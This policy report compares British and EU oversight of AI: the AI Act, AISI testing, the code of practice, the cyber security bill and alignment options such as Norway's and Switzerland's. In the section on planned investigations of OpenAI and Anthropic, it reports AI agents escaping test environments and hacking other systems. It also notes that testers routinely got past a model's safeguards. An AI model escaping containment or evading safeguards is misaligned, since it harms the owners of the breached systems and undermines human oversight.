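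To add the Act, the two sides would have to go through several steps:

1. The EU proposes a decision, as the Commission did in March 2025.
2. The two sides exchange views. According to Tughans' *Emerging AI laws and regulations*, the Act was on the agenda when their specialised committee on the Framework met that June.
3. The Northern Ireland Assembly votes on an "applicability motion", which needs support from both unionists and nationalists.
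4. British and EU representatives take the decision at a meeting of the Joint Committee. It then has the same legal force as the withdrawal agreement.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) describes the same procedure for an EU cybersecurity law. It adds that ministers can agree without a vote in the Assembly in exceptional circumstances, or if the law would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. If the UK copied the relevant parts of the Act for the whole country, ministers could probably rely on the second exception, because Great Britain and Northern Ireland would then have much the same rules.

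Even without an agreement, a Belfast machine maker may find the EU's AI requirements hard to avoid at home. Machinery sold in Northern Ireland needs a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets all the relevant EU rules. The Cabinet Office (2026) told the Assembly's committee that a manufacturer that ignored the AI requirements would probably struggle to get outside assessors to approve its machines, even if those requirements did not strictly apply in Northern Ireland.

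The government plans to update Great Britain's machinery rules in line with the EU's. It is considering including the EU rules' new AI requirements but has not promised to. Britain could therefore end up with similar rules for AI in machines while still rejecting the AI Act.

### Will British companies follow the Act at home?

Companies often adopt EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. If companies do the same with the AI Act, people in Britain could get some of its protection without Parliament passing a law.

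There is some evidence that companies follow the Act voluntarily. Nearly half of the companies that mention it in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). Most machinery makers already focus mainly on the EU market, and the British government expects them to meet the AI requirements as part of normal business.

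The evidence on disclosures is weaker than it seems because it covers only companies that chose to mention the Act, and a company can cite a law in its annual report without changing its products. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can yet say how many companies will follow them where they don't have to.

Software is also easier to divide by country than machinery. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Its main dispute was over data protection rather than the AI Act, but the episode shows that a company can keep a product out of the EU instead of applying EU rules everywhere.

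The effect will probably vary between duties, even within a single product. If the Bristol company removes a bias against women from its model for German customers, it has little reason to keep selling the biased version in Britain. Once its engineers have built automatic logs and a button that lets recruiters overrule the ranking, it also has little reason to leave them out of the British version.

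Registering the software in the EU's database doesn't help British customers, and the duty to explain decisions falls on employers. A woman who applies for a job in Leeds might therefore benefit from the fairer model, but she would have to rely on British law to find out why an employer rejected her.

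## How does each side oversee the most powerful AI models?

The European Commission has the legal power to demand information about the most powerful models, test them and, as a last resort, take them off the market. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a skilled team that often tests models before their release, which the EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission to do. But AISI depends on companies' cooperation for access and can't stop a release. Neither side requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

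### One new model under both systems

Suppose an American company is training a new model that it plans to sell in the EU and Britain in spring 2027. The training will use more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

| Question | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the company tell? | The Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Nobody |
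| Who tests the model before release? | The company, normally with outside evaluators if it has signed the code of practice | The company, and AISI if the company agrees |
| Can a public body demand access to test it? | Yes, the Commission can | AISI can't |
| What must the company publish? | A summary of the training content and, if it has signed the code, sometimes a summary of its safety work | Nothing specific to AI |
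| Who can stop the release? | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Nobody, on grounds of AI safety |

Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the Commission should often learn about a model months before the public does, whereas AISI learns about it when the company chooses to tell it.

The EU's publication duties are limited, and the public never sees most of the detailed technical documentation that companies give the authorities on request. In Britain, companies usually publish some safety results by choice, but not always on time. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. The pledge was voluntary, so no regulator could fine the company for breaking it.

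Some British regulators could still interrupt a release for other reasons. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, could order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, and a chatbot might not work without that data. But the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon wouldn't give the office grounds to act.

### The EU's code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, so the voluntary code of practice supplies it. Independent experts wrote the code with input from companies and other interested groups, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI code delayed until August* explains. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and only three weeks before the duties began.

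The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models pose systemic risk. These developers agree to examine four dangers in particular: that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it could help with serious cyberattacks, that it could manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans could lose control of it.

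If the American company has signed the safety chapter, it has to do the following:

1. **Write a safety framework.** The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It gives the framework to the AI Office.
2. **Test the model before release.** Qualified outside evaluators normally have to test it too. The company can do without them if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody suitable.
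3. **Report to the AI Office.** The report gives the test results and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the day of release, although the company can sometimes send an interim version and finish the full report within 15 working days.
4. **Report serious incidents.** The company has two days to send a first report if its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

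The AI Office may receive a model's safety report on the same day the public gets the model. Until then, the EU relies mostly on the company's judgement and on outside evaluators the company chooses.

The first companies to sign the code, in the summer of 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that haven't signed must still show in some other way that they meet their legal duties under the Act, and they can expect more questions from the AI Office.

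### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Suppose that, a month after the American company releases its model, researchers find that it is unusually good at helping people attack hospital networks. The Commission can ask the company for its test results and fine it if the answers are wrong or misleading. If the documents aren't enough to assess the risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The company has to give them access, which can include the source code.

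If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, for example with better safeguards against requests for help with hacking. It can also restrict the model's sale or order the company to withdraw it. A company that refuses access or ignores an order risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties.

Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European hospitals and banks that have built their software on it, so the Commission will probably try negotiation, binding promises and fines first. Its power to withdraw a model still gives a company a reason to take those steps seriously.

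### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time, against two of the leading developers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

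The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover testing before a model's release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted companies and universities to be able to experiment without doing the paperwork required for a finished product. The exemption seems to apply to a company testing an unreleased model on its own computers.

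The Commission could point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and that an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers has had effects well outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to collect data about how a system performs, and an accidental escape doesn't easily fit that definition.

The second reply looks stronger, but it depends on which model the company was testing. If the model was already on sale in the EU, the developer had to manage its risks and keep it secure. The Commission's guidelines also count later versions that the same company develops from the same main training run as the same model. A company could therefore find it hard to argue that an improved version of a released model was still only research.

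The dispute matters beyond these two companies because an advanced model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the Commission cannot enforce most of the Act's safety duties until the model is released. It would still receive the early notification, which the Act requires even before a model goes on sale.

### What AISI can do without legal powers

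AISI began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. No law gives it the right to access a model, so it tests only what developers agree to share.

Developers usually give AISI a nearly finished version of a model shortly before launch. AISI staff check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, how well it can act without supervision, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. Some developers have also provided versions without safeguards, which show more clearly what the model could do for someone who got round them. AISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

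In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI gave the model hacking tasks of varying difficulty, and it solved about a third of those at apprentice level, somewhat better than the best model AISI used for comparison. The testers could also routinely get round the model's safeguards. The two institutes tested the model before its release but published the results four weeks after Anthropic put it on sale.

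Models have become much better at hacking since then. AISI found that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Ministers and the security services can use such a result to prepare defences, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

Ministers also have to work constantly to maintain AISI's access. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with AI companies and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. Some of the talks took place at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and others at the United Nations in New York. They seem to have worked, because AISI was testing the latest models at the time, including Google's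 Gemini 4 Argon. But a government with a legal right to test models wouldn't have needed to ask for access in the same way.

Voluntary testing lets AISI examine a model before release without waiting for evidence that a company has broken a rule, and companies may be more open with testers who can't fine them. But a company in a hurry, or one with something to hide, can refuse, and the models it withholds may be those that most need testing.

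### New powers in the cyber security bill

The government has started to seek legal powers over AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as energy, healthcare and drinking water from cyberattacks. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment on AI. The amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

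A week earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that ministers were looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how investigators could understand AI incidents so that others could learn from them. He mentioned the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control of AI systems.

Smith, who criticises the plan, reads the new clause much more broadly. She says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The powers would apply to developers as "critical suppliers" to essential services. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the bill could cover both the model and its developer.

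If a water company used the American model to decide when to run its pumps and the model made a serious mistake, the clause might let the government demand the results of the developer's own tests. The EU looks mainly at how capable a model is, whereas this approach starts from who uses it. The difference may be small in practice for the best-known models, because at least one energy company or data centre is likely to use each of them.

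The government proposed the amendment late, which limited how closely Parliament could examine it. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the bill was introduced on 12 November 2025, and MPs finished their main work on it on 16 June 2026. The House of Lords held its detailed committee sessions on 1 and 3 September, more than six weeks before the government proposed the amendment. Smith expected a debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs had already passed the bill without the amendment, so they also had to approve the change before it could become law.

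The clause won't impose detailed duties on AI companies by itself. The government plans to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers an act gives them. Parliament can usually approve or reject such rules but not amend them. The consultation should show whether ministers want reports after incidents, tests before release, or both.

Some peers wanted ministers to go further and in September asked for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Such a power could cut off a dangerous model in British data centres or block British users from reaching it, but it couldn't stop the model from running on computers abroad. If hospitals depended on the model, switching it off could also cause an emergency.

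### The dispute of December 2026

MPs including Labour's Chi Onwurah want independent testing before companies release their most powerful models. In early December Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, partly backed them by calling for testing before release to become the norm. She also warned that AI tools could defeat encryption sooner than expected, EconoTimes reported.

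If every leading developer gave AISI enough time with each new model, that norm would give Metreweli much of what she asked for without a vote in Parliament. The MPs argue that Britain can't count on every company to do so.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained in a BBC interview on 6 December why he rejects a legal duty. According to Constantin, he said the problem would come if Britain took a legal step and then "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules but no companies left to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

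Reynolds is right that a British law couldn't remove the risks from models that companies train and use abroad. A criminal could still use an American or Chinese model to attack a British hospital. But a law can do some good. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It already does so for medicines, most of which are also sold in other countries.

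The minister's position is also in tension with the government's own amendment. If Smith is right about the clause, ministers asked in October for the power to make developers test their models. Reynolds could reasonably answer that a power to investigate incidents at water companies is very different from a general test that every model must pass before release. But if American companies are as sensitive to British law as he suggests, the clause carries some of the same risk.

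### Would a British law cost access to frontier models?

The EU offers the best test of this claim, because it has laws that Britain lacks and the same companies sell in both places. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain.

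The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Smith uses these figures to argue that regulation is already slowing British access to frontier models. The figures support part of the argument. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and missing releases it found to regulation, so rules can affect where companies release their products.

The main cause of the release delays was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The report suggests that the EU had more delays than Britain, despite similar laws, because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

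Delays varied widely by company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies. Models that ranked highest on a widely used index of AI capabilities always reached Britain without delay. The EU had to wait for one only once, in 2024, when Anthropic took 71 days to bring the web version of Claude 3 Opus to Europe. European software developers could still build products with that model from the first day.

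Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, all four companies released every public model in both the EU and Britain without a delay. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had been in force since August 2025.

This is fairly good evidence that companies will not abandon a large market as soon as it regulates AI. It is weaker evidence about the law Reynolds rejected, for three reasons.

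- **Timing.** The data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules. Companies may behave differently once they face fines or a real investigation.
- **The type of law.** The EU doesn't make companies wait for officials to test a model. A British law that did so could cause delays even if every company obeyed it willingly.
- **The size of the market.** The EU has about 450 million people and Britain has about 69 million. A company that would never give up the EU might decide that a separate British test wasn't worth the trouble.

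How much each of these matters would depend on how Parliament wrote the law. A rule that gave AISI two weeks with a finished model before the company could release it would burden companies much less than one that let officials hold a model back indefinitely. Reynolds's warning is more convincing against the second kind of law.

Officials have a narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The release data can't settle this, because a company could keep selling its models in Britain but stop sharing unreleased versions. It might do so if it thought AISI's findings would reach a regulator that could fine it. This is plausible, and it would be a real loss. But a law could also require companies to give AISI access as a condition of selling in Britain.

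Britain has good reason to want access to the newest models, because its defences would fall behind if attackers could use them and the government couldn't. Narayan told Parliament that government experts had used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments.

Yet the most serious recent loss of access resulted from American export controls, not European or British regulation. The controls that cut off Fable also led Anthropic to withdraw a version of its Mythos model that it had offered only to selected organisations. GovAI's report concludes that American national security concerns may now restrict European access more than regulation does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly describes companies increasingly restricting access to new models for security reasons.

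Having no AI law didn't protect Britain's access to Fable. To secure access to later models, ministers have to persuade Washington as well as the companies, whether or not Britain has a law on testing.

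## Which arrangements short of full alignment are possible?

Britain could follow the EU's rules only for the most powerful models, ask the EU to accept British test results, or work with the EU on standards and testing methods. None of these conflicts with what the government told Bloomberg in November 2026. A relationship like Norway's would conflict with it, because Norway adopts new single-market laws, including the AI Act. Switzerland, which is also outside the EU, is writing its own AI rules.

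| Option | What Britain would gain | What it would give up | Has the EU accepted anything similar? | Does the November statement rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the EU on the most powerful models | Legal powers over developers that already do most of the work for the EU | Perhaps some goodwill from Washington and the developers | Britain wouldn't need its consent | No, if Parliament makes the choice itself |
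| Mutual recognition of tests | Exporters could use British laboratories | Little | Yes, with the United States and Japan, among others | No |
| Shared standards and joint work on testing | Less duplicated work, and some influence | Little beyond staff time | Yes, some of it already happens | No |
| Norway's model | Full access to the single market | Control over its rules and over migration from the EU, plus regular payments | Yes, since 1994 | Yes |
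| Switzerland's model | Access in some sectors, with its own AI law | Probably payments and free movement | Yes, but it took decades | Not as far as AI is concerned |

### Following the EU only on the most powerful models

*In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (Meyers, 2024) proposes that Britain regulate broadly the same advanced models as the EU, with similar duties on safety testing, reporting and security. Britain would not copy the EU's rules for the much larger number of companies that build or use ordinary AI systems. Meyers wrote the paper for the Centre for European Reform just after Labour had promised a law on the most powerful models.

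Meyers bases his argument on the Brussels effect. Developers of large models want customers everywhere, partly because many models improve with feedback from users, so they will probably follow the EU's rules worldwide. If those rules slow innovation, Britain will be affected whether or not it copies them. Meyers accepts that this raises the question of whether Britain needs its own rules at all, but he argues that voluntary promises had already failed, because several developers broke their agreements with the previous British government. Under a British law, developers would also have to give information to a British authority, whereas under the EU's law they give it to the Commission.

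None of this applies to software for ranking job applicants. Countries disagree about which uses of AI are the most dangerous, and a company can easily use AI differently in each country. Meyers therefore wanted Britain to rely on its existing equality and employment laws, which could make it a more attractive place than the EU to try new uses. This half of his case is weaker, because those laws often give a rejected applicant no way to find out that the software was biased.

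Meyers also wanted developers to test their own models under the supervision of the AI Security Institute (AISI), because they know the models best and governments were short of experts. This advice is now outdated, because AISI has since built up a large technical team and Britain could require companies to test their models while still running its own tests.

#### Would a higher threshold work?

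Meyers wanted a higher and clearer threshold than the EU's, which he thought might cover many existing models. Labour had promised to regulate only a handful of companies.

An obvious candidate for a British threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold and the figure President Biden used for reporting duties in his 2023 executive order on AI. But a British law at that level would not cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the EU's threshold.

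That model could still be one of the most capable of its time, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computation. The figure would also be slow to change if Parliament wrote it into an act without giving ministers the power to amend it.

A higher threshold would therefore be clear but could miss the models that the law is for. Parliament could set the limit at 10^25 and accept that it would cover more models. It could also let AISI decide which models to cover based on test results. That would come closest to measuring danger but would bring back the official discretion that Meyers criticised. Or Parliament could regulate companies instead of models, for example those that develop general-purpose models and earn more than a certain amount a year. Revenue is easy to check, but the rule would miss a small company with a very capable model. Combining a revenue test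 with the 10^25 threshold would probably come closest to covering just the handful of companies Labour had in mind.

Developers would have little extra paperwork if Britain asked for documents they already prepare for the EU. But they would not get easier access to the EU market, because the Commission would still supervise them there. The obstacles are that the government wants an international agreement first and that Jonathan Reynolds fears a British law could deprive the country of access to new models.

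### Accepting each other's tests

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, wants the UK and the EU to agree on mutual recognition, which would help its members sell in the EU. Its *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026) also proposes an "AI assurance partnership" between AISI and the EU's AI Office, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026). Assurance means checking whether an AI system works as its maker claims, and giving customers or regulators the evidence.

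An agreement to recognise tests usually works like this:

1. The two sides choose the products that the agreement covers, such as medical devices.
2. Each government names laboratories that are competent to test against the other side's rules. The other side can challenge a laboratory it doesn't trust.
3. A laboratory in Cambridge tests a British scanner against the EU's rules and issues a certificate.
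4. The EU accepts the certificate. Its authorities can still inspect the scanner later and take it off the market if it is unsafe.

The UK and the EU could make an agreement on product testing without either side changing its product rules. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a testing body outside the EU can do the work of an EU-approved assessor if its country has such an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or an equivalent standard.

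The EU has agreements on product testing with countries such as the United States, Japan and Australia, but has turned down British proposals for one. One reason is that British laboratories compete with EU laboratories for certification business. In 2020 the EU's chief Brexit negotiator, Michel Barnier, questioned whether the EU should help Britain remain a centre for certifying products for the European market.

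Recognition also gives the EU leverage. In May 2021 Switzerland abandoned talks on a broader agreement with the EU, on the same day that new EU rules on medical devices took effect. The EU then declined to update the part of their recognition agreement that covered these devices, so Swiss manufacturers suddenly had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels. A British company that planned its exports around such an agreement would be taking a similar risk.

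The EU's record in finance suggests that Britain could copy the whole AI Act and still not get its tests recognised, although AI testing is a much smaller business. The EU can declare another country's financial rules "equivalent" to its own, which makes trade easier. Britain kept most EU financial rules when it left, but UK in a Changing Europe found that the EU has made only two such decisions in Britain's favour, while Britain has made 21 for the EU and its closest partners. The United States and Singapore have more decisions from the EU than Britain does, although their rules are much further from the EU's. The researchers attribute this to the EU's wish to build up its own capital markets instead of relying on London.

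Britain also has little official AI testing for the EU to recognise. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans to build up a market of independent assessors. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on making assurance a recognised profession only in June 2026. The EU is unlikely to treat a voluntary British scheme as equal to an assessment its own law requires. It would be easier to start by letting laboratories that already test medical devices check the AI in those devices against the EU's rules.

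The partnership between AISI and the AI Office could help the developers of the most powerful models. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice normally need outside evaluators before a release. If the AI Office counted AISI's tests toward this requirement, developers could avoid duplicate testing. But they share unreleased models with AISI voluntarily, and they might share less if the results went to an authority that can fine them. An agreement could let developers choose which results AISI passes on, although the AI Office might then see only the good ones.

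So far the EU has not offered to negotiate any of this. At the launch of techUK's report, a senior Commission official said the British government needed to persuade voters that closer technology ties and regulatory alignment would benefit both sides (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK must convince voters of benefit of closer European tech ties*). Three weeks later, a Commission spokesperson said current negotiations covered food standards, emissions trading and youth mobility, and that the EU was open to discussing any options Britain put forward (Anadolu, *EU says UK remains close partner amid ongoing technical talks*).

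The November statement leaves Britain free to propose an agreement on testing, since such an agreement would not change British law. The government would have a problem only if the EU required Britain to align with the AI Act in return.

### Sharing standards and testing methods

The AI Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how to measure that. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Once the Commission has approved a standard, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The same presumption applies to British companies, so the Bristol company that makes ranking software could use the same standard as a competitor in Munich.

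British experts already help to write these standards in the European committees CEN and CENELEC. Britain has no vote on standards the Commission has requested, but its experts can still influence them because the committees usually decide by consensus. Their work can also have effects well beyond Europe, because 81% of CENELEC's standards are identical to global ones, according to Meyers.

He suggested that Britain go a step further and accept compliance with EU standards as compliance with any British AI law. If Parliament required sellers of hiring software to test it for bias, the Bristol company could then use the same test results in both markets. A seller with no customers in the EU could prove in another way that its software was fair. Britain wouldn't need the EU's permission, just as it didn't need permission to accept the EU's CE mark. But committees in which Britain has limited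 influence would shape what British companies do in practice. Parliament could stop accepting a standard it disliked, but companies that had built their products around it would object.

AISI and the AI Office already work together on AI safety and security, according to *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026). Britain and the EU have contributed to international reports on AI safety and worked on shared ways to measure what advanced models can do. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., 2025) finds that the mandates of AISI and the AI Office overlap, and distinguishes four levels of engagement between the two bodies: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation.

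Testing methods are a good subject for close collaboration between AISI and the Commission. If both gave models the same hacking tasks, their scores would be comparable, and neither would have to design every test alone. Enforcement has to stay separate, because only the Commission can fine a developer under the Act and AISI has no such powers.

Sharing results about a particular model is harder. Under rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, usually after a public call for applications. According to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the experts must declare their interests and keep company secrets, and the developer can object to them. The Commission can also forbid the developer to log how the Commission uses the model during the evaluation. British specialists have the right experience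 for this work, but an employee of a foreign government might struggle to show that they were independent.

The regulation of online platforms offers a useful precedent. In May 2024 the Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, agreed to organise joint training, expert discussions and studies on subjects such as protecting children. Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act and the Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, which are different laws with similar aims. An agreement on AI would be less balanced, because Britain has no regulator with the AI Office's powers.

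This kind of cooperation would mainly require Britain to commit its specialists' time. It gives British companies no new rights in the EU, which is largely why the EU can agree to it so easily. It fits the November statement, and British diplomats publicly supported more of it in September.

### How Norway is adopting the AI Act

Norway isn't an EU member but belongs to the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), together with Iceland and Liechtenstein. New EU laws do not apply there automatically. The Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* describes the continuous addition of single-market laws to the EEA Agreement as a condition of taking part. It happens in several steps:

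1. The EU adopts a law that affects the single market. Norway can comment on the draft but has no vote.
2. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the EU negotiate any changes needed to make the law work outside the EU.
3. Their Joint Committee decides to add the law to the EEA Agreement.
4. If the decision needs the Norwegian parliament's consent, it takes effect for Norway only after parliament has given it.
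5. Norway puts the law into force at home, if necessary by passing an act of its own.

Norway has a formal right to refuse a new EU law but has never used it. A refusal could endanger its whole arrangement with the EU, according to UK in a Changing Europe. Norway is sometimes slow to adopt laws, though, and the EU complains about the backlog, especially a set of energy laws that the Norwegian government has deliberately not implemented.

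The AI Act is also late in reaching Norway. Norway consulted on a draft law in 2025 and planned to bring it into force in late summer 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026) reported that in August the government said it hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, but that the timing depended partly on negotiations with the EU. Norway then had to consult again because the EU had changed the Act. The second consultation opened on 30 October, according to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026). In mid-November the Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement.

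For now, a software company in Bergen, like one in Bristol, has to follow the Act for systems used in the EU but not for those it sells at home. Once Norway has adopted the Act, the Bergen company will have to follow it at home too. In return, it should be treated as if it were based in the EU and no longer need a representative there.

Norway also has less to lose than Britain would. Its government says that few or no Norwegian companies provide general-purpose models, so the Commission's powers over those models hardly affect its industry. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and several well-funded start-ups. Under the same arrangement, it would have to accept the EU's rules for them without a vote, along with free movement and regular payments. Labour's 2024 manifesto ruled this option out, and so does the November statement, for as long as the government stands by that statement.

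Britain can still work closely with Norway on AI. On 12 November 2026, in the same month as the statement to Bloomberg, ministers from the two countries signed a declaration in Oslo. They promised to strengthen cooperation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, by sharing good practice on security and testing and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also want international AI rules to be more "complementary and interoperable", so that different rules work together.

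Norway is adopting the AI Act and the UK has refused to, and neither asked the other to change course. Their declaration is easy to agree to because it is not legally binding, gives nobody better market access, and concerns a country where the Act doesn't apply yet. AISI's work with the AI Office is stronger evidence that cooperation doesn't require identical laws, because the EU already enforces its rules for the most powerful models.

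### Switzerland's own AI rules

Switzerland stayed out of the EEA and negotiates its access to the single market sector by sector. When it reviewed its AI policy, it considered following the EU's approach. According to CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, doing so could have made it easier to sell in the EU but would have placed a heavier burden on companies.

In February 2025 the Swiss government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI instead of aligning fully with the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its convention commits countries to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. Each country has much freedom in how it applies those commitments to private companies.

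Switzerland plans to change sector-specific laws where it can and reserve general rules for matters that affect fundamental rights. A draft law will cover transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to the Federal Office of Communications. Public consultation is due in spring 2027.

This is close to what Britain already does, and Britain and the EU have signed the same convention. Parliament could pass a similar law to fill some of the gaps in British protection, such as the lack of any duty on sellers to look for bias, without accepting anything from the EU. The November statement does not prevent this.

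Copying Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU would be much harder. UK in a Changing Europe expects that the EU would ask Britain for budget payments and free movement, and notes that the Swiss took half a century to reach their present arrangements. Even those arrangements don't exempt Swiss companies from the AI Act when they export to the EU. Mondaq's *Switzerland sets its course on AI legislation* explains that their high-risk products still have to go through the EU's conformity assessment. A Zurich company selling ranking software to a German employer would have to complete the same checks as the one in Bristol.
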